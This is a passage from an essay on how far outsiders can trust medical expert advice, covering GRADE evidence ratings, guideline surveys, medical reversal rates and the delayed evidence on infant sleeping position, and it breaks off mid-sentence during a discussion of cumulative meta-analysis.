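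These thresholds make sense because a hidden confounder can seldom produce such a large difference. Suppose front sleeping is harmless, but some other factor multiplies the risk of death by k. If a share p₁ of front sleepers and a share p₀ of back sleepers have that factor, researchers will see front sleepers die more often by a ratio of

(1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1))

Even if the factor makes death five times as likely and is present in 60% of front sleepers but only 20% of back sleepers, the ratio is 3.4/1.8, or about 1.9. To produce a ratio of 4.46, it would have to be present in every front sleeper and only about 3% of back sleepers.

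By this standard, the 43% fall in neural tube defects after Chile fortified its flour wouldn't be large enough on its own to raise the rating, because it falls just short of a halving.

A second reason to rate evidence higher is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. This pattern can mislead, though. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee were more likely to get pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking. The more people smoked, the more coffee they drank.

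Reviewers need judgement throughout. Guyatt and colleagues compare three reviews in which one team counted a study as high-risk if it had one serious fault, another required two, and a third required three. Nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias, and Guyatt and colleagues doubt anyone ever will. An outsider who relies on a GRADE rating is therefore still deferring to experts, but these experts have to give their reasons. Even if she can't tell whether a trial's randomisation was properly concealed, she can often tell whether its patients were like her.

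### Certainty and strength

GRADE panels also label each recommendation strong or conditional (also called weak). Guyatt (2025) says in *Core GRADE 7* that panels should make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. In the American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment*, "we recommend" signals a strong recommendation and "we suggest" a weak one.

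High-certainty evidence does not always justify a strong recommendation. Suppose excellent trials show that a drug prevents two strokes in every hundred patients and causes two serious bleeds. The certainty is high, but the recommendation should be conditional, because some patients fear a stroke more and others fear a bleed more. Guyatt says that panels should generally keep strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, and make conditional ones when certainty is low, except in special circumstances.

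*Strength of recommendations in WHO guidelines using GRADE was associated with uptake* (Nasser, Cooke and colleagues, 2014) compared WHO advice on HIV and tuberculosis with the national guidelines of 20 low- and middle-income countries. It found that the strength of a recommendation was associated with whether countries adopted it.

### What surveys of guidelines have found

Researchers have counted how often advice has strong evidence behind it. Cardiology is a good field to check because heart disease is common and drug companies have paid for many large trials. Fanaroff and colleagues reviewed 26 current guidelines from the main American heart societies and 25 from the European Society of Cardiology. These guidelines grade the evidence for each recommendation. Level A means several randomised trials or one large randomised trial, level B means a single trial or observational studies, and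 level C means expert opinion only.

Only 248 of the 2,930 American recommendations (8.5%) were at level A. Even among firm recommendations to do or avoid something, 13% were at level A and 38% at level C. The evidence hadn't improved over time either. In the 16 American guidelines with an earlier version, the typical share at level A was 9.0%, compared with 11.7% in the earlier versions.

Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, repeated the exercise for 76 American and European guidelines from 2013 to 2024. The share of recommendations at level A was stable at about 14%.

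| Survey | Recommendations | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanaroff and colleagues, American guidelines | 2,930 | 8.5% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, European guidelines | 3,399 | 14.2% | 31.0% | 54.8% |
| Gomes and colleagues, both | 10,923 | 14.1% | 40.0% | 46.0% |

Gomes and colleagues also checked how the committees searched for evidence. Of the 47 European guidelines, 45 didn't declare a systematic search for studies, while 27 of the 29 American ones described theirs. This may matter more than the letters, because a committee that hasn't searched systematically can miss studies that contradict its advice, and because a reader can look for a description of the search without knowing any cardiology.

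*World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers all 116 guidelines that WHO issued from 2007 to 2012. In 43 of them, the panels used GRADE to rate both the strength of their recommendations and the certainty of the evidence. Those 43 guidelines contained 289 strong recommendations. The panels rated the evidence low for 95 of these and very low for 65, so 55% of the strong recommendations relied on evidence that the panels themselves considered poor.

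Many of the same researchers then examined those 160 recommendations one by one in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (Alexander, Brito and colleagues, 2016). They judged that 25 fitted one of the situations in which GRADE allows a strong recommendation on low-quality evidence. In 33 cases the evidence was better than the panel's rating implied. Another 29 were good practice statements, advice so obviously sensible that nobody needs to test it. The remaining 73 should have been conditional.

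The 73 errors make up a quarter of all the strong recommendations. That is a lot of overconfident advice, but less than half of what the headline figure of 55% suggests. The reviewers included some of the people who developed GRADE, and other experts might have excused more cases. In these 73 cases, the reviewers thought WHO should have said "we suggest" instead of "we recommend". They did not find that the treatments didn't work.

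Newer guidelines from American medical societies have a similar gap. Qureshi, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations*, analysed 7,582 recommendations in 309 guidelines from 2019 to 2023. The societies called 2,303 of them strong, but 73% of these lacked evidence rated as strong. That figure overstates the problem, because it includes the 34% with moderate evidence, which GRADE accepts as a basis for strong advice. The more worrying cases are the 20% with weak or very weak evidence and the 20% with no evidence or no rating. A reader can't tell from a missing rating whether the committee found nothing or just didn't grade what it found.

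### When delay is deadly

Strong advice on weak evidence can be right if people would die waiting for better evidence. When WHO had to advise on avian flu, it had only indirect evidence for the drug oseltamivir, from patients with seasonal flu. Avian flu killed many of those who caught it and there was no effective alternative, so WHO strongly recommended the drug.

Suppose a disease kills half of those who catch it. A panel thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a drug would save 10 of every 100 patients, and that otherwise it has no benefit. The expected gain is 2 lives per 100 patients, against an expected loss of 0.1 if side effects kill one patient in a thousand. The panel should strongly recommend the drug even though it thinks the drug probably doesn't work. Readers would be wrong to take the strong recommendation as a sign that the panel was confident in the drug, or to refuse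 the drug because the evidence was weak.

This is one of five situations in MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for people who write guidelines with its software. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The other four favour the option that seems safer or cheaper. For example, an international panel advised against giving azathioprine with prednisone to people with pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, because the benefit was uncertain and the harm was well established.

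Urgency doesn't justify every strong recommendation made in an emergency. *The evidence supporting AHA guidelines on adult cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR)* reports that cardiac arrest kills about 90% of the 350,000 Americans who have one each year, so a rescuer has little to lose by trying something unproven. But if there are two unproven drugs, urgency is a reason to give one of them quickly, not to prefer either. And since Alexander and colleagues found that only 25 of WHO's 160 cases fitted any of the five situations, an outsider shouldn't assume that a panel has a good reason of this kind when it hasn't given one.

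### Advice that nobody has tested in a trial

A lack of trials isn't evidence that a treatment fails. Nobody has run a randomised trial of insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, because patients almost always did badly before insulin and do much better with it. Guyatt and colleagues put adrenaline for severe allergic reactions and dialysis for terminal kidney failure in the same class.

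Some questions about harm don't need a comparison group either. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, 1.64 per thousand were hospitalized with bleeding within 30 days, and 0.85 per thousand with a perforated bowel. Hardly anyone has these problems in a given month without a colonoscopy, so the procedure must have caused nearly all of them. Under GRADE this counts as high-certainty evidence, even without a control group.

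In other cases nobody has had a reason to pay for a trial. Fanaroff, Fudim and colleagues (2020) point out that the incentives to run trials differ by topic. A company can profit from showing that its new drug works, but few can profit from showing how often a doctor should see a patient. *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a survey of 24 guidelines, lists 35 recommendations on removing donor lungs for transplant, none of them at level A.

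Much of this advice is probably right, but people can make the same excuses for advice that is wrong. "We can see that it works" is a good argument for insulin because it was so predictable what would happen to untreated patients. It is a poor argument for a back pain treatment, since most people with back pain get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The less predictable the outcome would have been without the treatment, the more the lack of a trial should bother an outsider.

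### Refusing to look beyond the trials

In a 2021 essay about how people who think in terms of prior probabilities should defer to experts, John Halstead argues that many experts rely too heavily on published studies of the exact question and neglect theory, common sense and evidence from related subjects. He calls this habit "myopic empiricism", a term he borrows from the economist Bryan Caplan.

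His clearest example is the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19. Early in 2021 almost half of EU countries barred people over 65 from having it, partly because the original trials had too few older participants to show how well it worked for them. But the trials had shown that it worked well in younger adults, and Halstead argues that immune systems are similar enough across ages that protection was very unlikely to collapse at 65. An inconclusive result from so few older participants was as weak a reason to doubt the vaccine as the small Cardiff trial was to doubt folic acid.

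He was right about the vaccine's effect, but an inference beyond the trials can be sound about a treatment's benefits and miss its harms. Germany and France began to lift their limits in March 2021, after data from Britain showed that the vaccine protected older people. Later that month, both countries stopped giving it to younger adults because of rare blood clots. The trials had been too small to detect the clots, and reasoning from how vaccines usually work wouldn't have predicted them.

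The example is a better argument against misusing evidence-based medicine than against the method itself. The mistake was to treat "no good trial in this age group" as "no evidence". Under GRADE, doubt about whether results in younger adults apply to older ones counts as indirectness, and reviewers lower the rating according to how likely it is that the effect differs substantially. A reviewer who shared Halstead's view of the immune system might lower the rating from high to moderate or leave it alone, and either rating would support a strong recommendation.

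As with the Bank of Japan, an outsider could reach her answer without overruling the experts as a group, because more than half of EU countries had not barred older people from the vaccine.

Halstead advises deferring to experts about what the published research has found, and treating that as one input into your own judgement. How well this works depends on the quality of your prior, as another of his examples shows. He is 98% confident that minimum wages reduce employers' demand for labour. He supposes that a study would find no effect 30% of the time if the effect is real and 70% of the time if it isn't. A study that finds no effect would then lower his confidence only to 95.5%, but it would lower the confidence of someone who started at 80% to 63%. One reader called the 98% extremely unreasonable for anyone who hadn't thoroughly studied the theory and its critics, and Halstead replied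 that it was too low.

Neither could have settled this by pointing to the study, because they disagreed about the prior. Most economists in Halstead's example also have a prior, and they have seen more of the evidence. The vaccine example is stronger because immunologists accept the general knowledge behind it, that vaccines which work in adults of 60 rarely fail completely in adults of 70. When the outsider's prior comes from a theory that the experts know well but mostly give less weight than she does, she is again preferring her own judgement to theirs.

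Some experts are also less short-sighted than the headlines suggest. Halstead criticises health bodies for claiming at the start of the pandemic that masks didn't work, but one of his readers pointed out that the WHO was already telling people with symptoms to wear them.

### How far a poor rating should lower confidence

The American cardiology figures give a rough idea of how much an outsider can learn from a rating. Suppose that one in ten of the 2,930 recommendations, or 293, is wrong. (Estimating the real share would take studies of how often trials overturn established advice.) Suppose also that all 293 are below level A, which makes the rating as informative as it could be. Then about 11% of the 2,682 recommendations below level A would be wrong, and learning that a recommendation lacks level A evidence would lower confidence in it from 90% to 89% at most. The drop is small because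 more than nine in ten recommendations lack level A evidence, so lacking it does little to distinguish the bad ones.

If all 293 errors were among the 1,217 level C recommendations, which have only expert opinion behind them, 24% of them would be wrong, and confidence in any one should fall from 90% to 76%. Some errors will be at level B, so the fall should be smaller.

These limits depend on how common errors are. If three in ten recommendations were wrong and all the wrong ones were at level C, most level C advice would be wrong. Anyone concluding from a poor rating alone that advice is probably false would need to show that errors are that common and that concentrated.

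A poor evidence rating doesn't support the opposite advice. If a panel has low certainty that a drug prevents strokes because the trials were small, those trials are equally poor evidence that it doesn't. The rating should make readers more open to other evidence, much as a low opinion of an institution's incentives does. A patient who lowers her confidence from 95% to 70% after seeing a poor rating still thinks the advice is probably right, but a critic could now change her mind with a much weaker argument.

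## How often established advice turns out to be wrong

How often experts are wrong affects both how much a poor evidence rating should lower confidence in their advice and how strong the case for deferring to them is. If experts are wrong on one question in ten, an outsider needs evidence that is more than 9 times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right (a likelihood ratio above 9) to justify overriding them. If they are wrong on four in ten, a ratio above 1.5 is enough. People who disagree about deference may just be assuming different error rates.

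Medicine is a good field for estimating how often established advice is wrong, because researchers sometimes run randomised trials of things doctors already do. They call it a reversal when such a trial shows that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or than doing less.

### Reversals in medical trials

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covers 7,036 articles from *JAMA* and the *Lancet* (2003 to 2017) and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2011 to 2017). Of these, 3,017 reported randomised trials of a medical practice. Two readers classified each practice as new or established and each result as positive, negative or inconclusive. They counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they found proof that doctors used it outside trials. Established practices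 got negative results in 415 trials. The researchers then looked for a systematic review covering each of these and dropped 19 because the review contradicted the trial, which left 396.

The 396 reversals make up 13% of all the randomised trials. But 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which could not be reversed because nobody had adopted them yet. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share is 24%.

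Some of the reversed practices had strong official backing. Obstetricians' colleges in the United States and Britain supported immediate delivery when a woman's waters broke at 34 weeks or later, because they feared the baby would catch an infection. In a trial of more than 1,800 women, 2% of the babies delivered at once had sepsis, compared with 3% of those whose mothers waited. That difference could easily be due to chance. The babies delivered at once had more trouble breathing.

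Other counts give quite different rates. *A decade of reversal* (2013), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, covered the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of 363 trials of established practices, 146 reversed the practice (40%), 138 reaffirmed it (38%), and the rest were inconclusive. *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* covered six specialist journals from 2015 to 2019 and found 52 reversals in 212 trials of established practices, or 25%.

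The rate for cancer is lower. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology*, found 64 reversals in three leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. They put this at 4% of trials, which they take as a sign that most cancer practices have evidence behind them. Here too, the percentage is a share of all trials, including those of new treatments. Of the 495 trials of established practices, 13% were reversals.

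### What a reversal means

Reversed practices usually turn out to have been useless, and much less often dangerous. In one trial, 18 of 276 elderly people prescribed padded hip protectors broke a hip, compared with 20 of 285 who were not. People who followed that advice wasted some money and effort. Some reversed practices did harm. Thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke, left the rate of blood clots about the same (10% with them, 10.5% without) and raised the rate of adverse events from 1% to 5%. Even then, the trial supported only doing less, and gave no evidence for an outsider's rival treatment.

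Some of the 396 reversals may not be errors. Herrera-Perez and colleagues coded a trial as negative if it failed to show a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, which can happen even when the benefit is real. One of their examples is a trial of yearly mammograms from around age 40, which included 160,921 women. After about eleven years, the women offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with an uncertainty range from 34% fewer to 4% more. Because that range includes zero, the researchers list the trial as a reversal of the American Cancer Society's former advice to screen women in their forties.

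Yet if the logarithm of the estimate has roughly a normal distribution, this result is about three and a half times as likely if screening cuts deaths by a fifth as if it does nothing. The trial slightly strengthened the case that screening prevents deaths. (Screening also leads to unnecessary treatment, so the old advice could still have been bad.)

Mistakes like this can add up. Suppose that 90 of 100 established practices work, and that each of the 100 gets a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit. Eighteen of the good practices will fail their trials along with the ten useless ones. The apparent reversal rate will be 28%, and nearly two-thirds of the reversals will be false.

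The search for systematic reviews was meant to catch such cases, but it caught only some. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%) and were inconclusive about 109. The other 78 had no review. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the rate from 24% to 13%. Even those confirmations were not entirely independent, because a review counted as confirming a trial only if it included that trial.

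A practice can also fail on average and still work for some patients. Haslam and colleagues give the example of erlotinib and gefitinib, two drugs that regulators approved for advanced lung cancer after a trial showed a small gain in survival. Several later trials found no gain. Further research showed that the drugs worked in patients whose tumours had particular mutations.

Not every reversed practice had official support. Reviewers of the 2019 paper, whose comments *eLife* published, asked whether its definition was too permissive, since some of the practices might never have been in guidelines or in wide use. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called this a fair point and said that use might range from "some use to near total use". One of the reversals is vitamin A for newborns in Africa. A specialist group on vitamin A supported it, but the World Health Organization had said there was not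 enough evidence to recommend it, so a health worker who deferred to WHO would have avoided the mistake. Another reversal is wearable fitness trackers for weight loss. The list also counts trials rather than practices, so the same practice can appear more than once, as heart bypass surgery on a beating heart does.

### Which practices get a trial

Researchers tend to test an established medical practice when they have some reason to suspect it. Nobody will run a trial of whether insulin works for diabetic ketoacidosis, for example, because nobody doubts that it does. If researchers' suspicions are better than chance, bad practices will be over-represented among the ones they test.

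In terms of odds, the effect is simple. Let k be how many times likelier a wrong practice is to get a trial than a right one. Then

odds of being wrong among tested practices = k × odds of being wrong among all practices

Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices are wrong, and researchers test 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, so a wrong practice is three times as likely to be tested (k = 3). They will test 120 practices and find that 30 of them, or 25%, are wrong, although only 10% of all the practices are wrong.

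| Count | Reversals among trials of established practices | Share of all practices wrong if k = 3 | If k = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 of 1,644 (24%) | 10% | 39% |
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 of 363 (40%) | 18% | 57% |
| *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* | 52 of 212 (25%) | 10% | 39% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 64 of 495 (13%) | 5% | 23% |

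The last column is there because k could be below 1. A company that already sells a treatment has little to gain from a trial that might show it is useless. According to Haslam and colleagues, industry helped to fund 78% of randomised cancer trials over a similar period, but only 41% of the trials that reversed a practice. If bad practices survive partly because someone profits from not testing them, the published counts miss many errors. They also miss errors that nobody has had time to find. The cancer practices had been in use for a median of nine years before the trials that reversed them, and one had been in use for fifty years.

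Across medicine as a whole, k is unlikely to be below 1, since that would mean doctors' doubts were worse than useless as a guide to what to test. But it could easily be below 1 for a profitable drug or device.

Editors may add to the bias by preferring surprising results, such as trials that overturn standard care. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, trials of new practices favoured the new practice 77% of the time, while trials of old practices favoured the old one only 38% of the time, which is consistent with such a preference. But the 77% figure may be high because companies save their large trials for new drugs that look promising.

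Direct evidence about editors is weak. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* compared journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Later-stage trials with negative results appeared in journals with a higher median impact factor than those with positive results (9.9 against 6.0), but there was no clear difference among all the published trials. *Journal impact factor, trial effect size, and methodological quality appear scantly related* compared trials that addressed the same question and also found no clear link between effect size and impact factor, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

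### Following the recommendations instead

Another approach is to follow recommendations from one edition of a guideline to the next. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) did this for 619 strong recommendations from 11 American heart guidelines published between 1998 and 2007. The committees kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and left out 10.8%.

Committees were more likely to keep recommendations that had stronger evidence. They kept 90.5% of those with several randomised trials behind them, 81.0% of those with one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those that relied on expert opinion. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarises research for doctors, committees downgraded or reversed only 3.8% of the recommendations in the best-supported group. Ratings therefore help predict how long advice will last, and the gap between the groups is about as large as the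 rough limits worked out earlier for American cardiology would allow. The share of recommendations kept varied more between guidelines, from 15.4% to 94.1%.

These figures have the opposite weakness to the trial counts. A committee can keep bad advice for decades if nobody tests it, so the true error rate may be higher than 9.2%. It may also be lower, because downgrading "do this" to "consider this" doesn't mean the original advice was wrong, and committees often drop a recommendation because a better option has become available.

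The two methods can give very different impressions of the same specialty. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) examined 129 gut and liver disease guidelines with at least two editions and found only 11 recommendations that a later edition had reversed without replacing them. Each guideline contains many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation must be tiny. Yet a quarter of the gastroenterology trials that tested established practices reversed them. The gap arises partly because the guideline study defined reversal strictly, partly because some advice has not been tested, and partly because many reversed practices were never in a guideline. Committees also did not always wait for evidence before reversing advice. One society cited no studies for either its original advice on monitoring patients with liver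 failure or the reversal.

In *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices*, Kacew, Haslam and colleagues (2024) listed the US government's recommendations and authorisations for Covid-19, then searched for randomised trials of each one. Officials had recommended 224 new practices. Researchers had tested 72 of them, and 25 of those (35%) were no better than the alternative. The failures included hydroxychloroquine, which a pooled analysis later linked to more deaths, and blood plasma from recovered patients.

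We don't know how many of the other 152 practices worked. Officials were wrong 11% of the time if all of them were sound and 79% of the time if none worked. The 35% figure is right for the whole set only if the tested practices were typical. Kacew and colleagues think some people may be reassured that the error rate in an emergency was about the same as their earlier work had found in ordinary medicine. The match would be more reassuring if the two rates came from different methods. Vinay Prasad, a physician who has written about reversals for years, is an author of most of these counts, so any fault in how they define a reversal probably affects them all.

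### Experts' forecasts outside medicine

In foreign policy and economics, trials are rarer, so researchers often score experts' predictions instead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for about twenty years and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, asking them to give the probability of future events. A typical question had three possible answers, such as increase, decrease or stay about the same. On average the experts did roughly as well as if they had given each answer an equal chance, and simple rules that projected recent trends forward did better. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than outside it.

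This record is bad, but it mostly covers predictions of events, while official advice more often depends on what a measure will do. The answers to Tetlock's questions were also in doubt, which makes the questions more like the practices that get tested in trials than like most of what experts believe.

Predictions of experimental results are closer to policy advice. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website where people forecast the results of social science studies before they come out. The data included 53,298 forecasts, and results for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger.

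Readers could reasonably expect a new social programme to achieve less than its supporters predict, and still trust an average of several predictions to tell a promising programme from a weak one. A forecaster's confidence is a poor reason to choose them, because people who were more confident in their accuracy tended to be less accurate. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study made no difference.

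That last result weakens the case for deferring to specialists, but the Forecasting Collaborative, in which teams of social scientists predicted changes in society, supports it. UCLA Anderson Review reports that teams were more accurate if they had published on the topic or mixed several disciplines. Confidence again did not help. The two findings may be compatible, because belonging to a field is a much looser qualification than having published on the exact question, and predicting a social trend is a different task from predicting the result of an experiment. If so, an outsider should look for people who have worked on the particular question.

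### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Each figure so far comes from a different reference class, and the choice of class can decide an argument before anyone looks at the evidence.

If the pregnant woman taking folic acid tablets thinks of the advice as an established medical practice, she might use the 24% from the three leading journals and start out 76% confident the advice is right. If she thinks of it as strong advice backed by randomised trials, she might use the 3.8% from cardiology and start at 96%. If a critic then shows her evidence that is five times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right, her confidence falls from 76% to 39% in the first case, and she sides with the critic. In the second case it falls from 96% to about 83%, and she keeps taking the tablets.

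The critic will prefer the first class and the health department the second. She can't choose between them by picking the class that most resembles her case, because her case resembles many. A critic might point out that 53 of the 396 reversals involved vitamins, supplements or food. That doesn't give her a reversal rate for vitamins, because nobody has said how many vitamin trials didn't lead to a reversal.

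The best starting estimate depends on how the case came to her attention. The counts of trials cover practices that researchers had decided to test, so they are the right starting point if she hears that a large trial of an established practice is about to report. A 24% chance of a reversal is then a sensible guess, and 40% isn't absurd. For a recommendation picked at random from a guideline, the follow-up of the heart guidelines is a better match, with adjustments for the evidence behind the recommendation. For advice that officials issued in a hurry about a new disease, the Covid-19 figure is closer, and 95% confidence would have been far too high.

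She should also choose the class before she hears the objection, using only features she could have known in advance, such as the kind of evidence and how quickly officials had to act. Otherwise she will be tempted to look for the class that gives the answer she already favours. When two classes seem equally good, she can try both. If the folic acid tablets are worth taking at 39%, as they are for someone who would take them at 10%, she doesn't need to choose between the classes.

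### What would settle the rate

None of these counts follows a random sample of official advice until it proves right or wrong. A register could do this by drawing recommendations at random on the day officials issue them, recording the grade of evidence and how confident the panel was, and reporting what later research found. It would distinguish harmful advice, advice that had no effect, and advice that something better replaced.

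*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked the recommendations in the Covid-19 guidelines of NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, from March 2020 to August 2022. It recorded when NICE published each recommendation, when NICE decided to change it, and whether the evidence had changed substantially. Keeping such records is therefore feasible, at least for an agency that tracks its own advice. But two and a half years is short compared with the median of nine years that the cancer practices had lasted before a trial overturned them.

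Testing the recommendations is harder. If about 400 of them each got a clear verdict, researchers could estimate an error rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points. But if two-thirds never got a trial, as happened with Covid-19 recommendations, the register would have the same gap as the existing counts, no matter how many recommendations it followed. Someone would have to randomly choose which recommendations to test, excluding treatments like insulin that would be unethical to withhold.

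Even a small lottery would be useful. If 50 recommendations drawn this way were tested in trials large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit, and five failed, the error rate among the testable ones would probably be between 3% and 22%. People who almost always defer and people who check for warning signs could still disagree, but the result would rule out the idea that two in five pieces of official advice are wrong.

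## Whether experts have seen all the data

Better trials often show that established advice was wrong, and the experts aren't at fault for not knowing results that didn't exist yet. But sometimes the evidence already existed and the experts hadn't used it.

Arguments for deference usually assume that experts have seen all the relevant evidence. Grundmann's case for ignoring your own reasons applies only if you have no grounds to think the expert lacks relevant evidence. In Lewis's example, two judges of trees have told each other everything they noticed. A patient reading a guideline can't see which studies the committee read, so she assumes it read the important ones. That assumption was wrong in four well-documented cases, involving babies' sleeping position, heart attack treatment, a flu drug and government debt.

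### Studies that nobody had put together

For decades, many popular books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on baby care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002, and found this advice in texts published from 1943 to 1988. Benjamin Spock, the best known of the baby-book authors, recommended back sleeping in his 1955 edition and front sleeping in 1956. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head, but nobody had tested whether front sleeping was safer.

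Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the death of a baby, usually during sleep, that a full investigation can't explain. By 1970 there were two case-control studies of sleeping position, one from London and one from Northern Ireland. A case-control study compares people who suffered some harm with similar people who didn't. These two covered 246 babies who had died and 326 living ones. Gilbert and colleagues pooled them and estimated that the odds of death were nearly three times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back (odds ratio 2.93, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47).

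The confidence interval is wide, but doctors should still have given the result some weight. If the logarithm of the estimate is roughly normally distributed, a result like this is about 12 times as likely if front sleeping triples the odds of death as if it has no effect. A doctor who was 95% confident that front sleeping was harmless should have lowered that confidence to about 60%. If we halve the likelihood ratio because case-control studies are easily biased, the doctor's confidence should still have fallen to about 76%. That leaves about a one-in-four chance that front sleeping triples a baby's risk of death, which far outweighs the benefit of a rounder head.

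"Available by 1970" is a slight exaggeration, because the London researchers did not publish their figures for the back and front positions until 1972, and then as a chart. Gilbert and colleagues got the numbers from one of the researchers decades later. Many studies compared the front with all other positions, and that comparison gave no statistically significant result until 1986, when five studies combined gave an odds ratio of 3.00 (1.69 to 5.31). Froggatt, who led the Northern Ireland study, doubted his own finding because it was significant only for the baby's usual position and not for the position the parents found it in. Then an American researcher reported that 85% of SIDS babies in a large study had died on their fronts, and said, without giving figures, that this was normal for the community.

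After that, nobody published a study of sleeping position until 1986. Several groups had collected data in the meantime. British researchers who had interviewed families between 1976 and 1979 published their results on position in 1988, and an American group with data from 1978 and 1979 did so in 1992. The first overview of the studies came out in 1988.

The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts also made its own harm harder to detect. When most books recommended front sleeping, the parents who followed them tended to have babies already at low risk, which made front sleeping look safer than it was. Once the advice changed, the remaining front sleepers came disproportionately from high-risk families. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. The pooled odds ratio for front sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the change and 6.91 in later ones. If this effect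 was equally strong in both periods, the true odds ratio was about 4.5 (the square root of 2.95 × 6.91), and babies whose families followed the official advice had about a third lower odds of death for reasons other than sleeping position. The same bias could have completely hidden a smaller danger.

Britain launched its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. Sudden infant deaths fell by 50 to 70% in many countries. *Sleeping Position*, a research summary by the British charity Lullaby Trust, gives the British rate as 2 per 1,000 births in 1989 and 0.5 per 1,000 in the decade after the campaign.

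Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review in 1970 of the risk factors for sudden infant death might have prevented over 10,000 deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia. Their British calculation, which they call crude, assumes that the rate of sudden infant death in England and Wales would have stayed at 0.6 per 1,000, its level just after the campaign, from 1974 to 1991. They counted every death above that rate, which came to 11,000, or nearly 12 a week. This attributes the whole difference to the advice on sleeping position and assumes that parents would have responded to two small studies as readily as they did to a national campaign. Someone who thinks the case only became convincing in 1986 would still count about five years of delay, or roughly 3,000 deaths in England and Wales at the same weekly rate.

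The evidence for putting babies to sleep on their backs still has a low formal rating. Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar (2022), in *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns*, pooled 26 studies and found that the odds of SIDS were about half as high for babies on their backs (odds ratio 0.51), but they called the evidence very uncertain under GRADE. One reason is that they compared back sleeping with front and side sleeping combined. Side sleeping is less dangerous than front sleeping, so the difference came out just short of the halving that would justify a higher rating. A parent who followed only highly rated evidence could still be ignoring the advice to put babies to sleep on their backs.

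A parent in the 1960s who compared several baby-care books would have found that they disagreed. One author wrote in 1953 that babies should never sleep on their stomachs because they might suffocate. Another dismissed front sleeping in 1966 as an American fashion. So front sleeping was standard advice but not an expert consensus, and neither side had much more than a theory.

### Reviews that lagged behind the trials

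There were many more trials of heart attack treatments, and most were randomised, but the experts who wrote textbooks were still years behind the results. In 1992 Antman, Lau, Kupelnick, Mosteller and Chalmers compared 30 years of expert review articles and textbook chapters with the evidence available at the time. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, a history by an editor who handled the paper and a founder of the Cochrane Collaboration, gives the main results.

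Antman and colleagues used cumulative meta-analysis, which means recalculating the pooled result every time a new trial comes out. Each trial gives an estimate yᵢ (usually the logarithm of an odds ratio) with standard error sᵢ, and its weight is wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², so larger trials count for more. Then

pooled estimate = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with standard error 1/√(Σwᵢ)

Suppose a drug cuts the death rate after a heart attack from 10% to 8.2%, and researchers run a series of trials, each with 400 patients on the drug and 400 without it. On the log-odds scale, the effect is about 0.22 and each trial's standard error is about 0.25, so each trial has only about a 14% chance of a statistically significant result. An expert who read the trials one at a time would see about six apparent failures for every success and would probably call the drug unproven. But pooling five trials would typically give a significant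 result, and pooling fourteen would typically give one so strong that a useless drug would produce it less than one time in a thousand.

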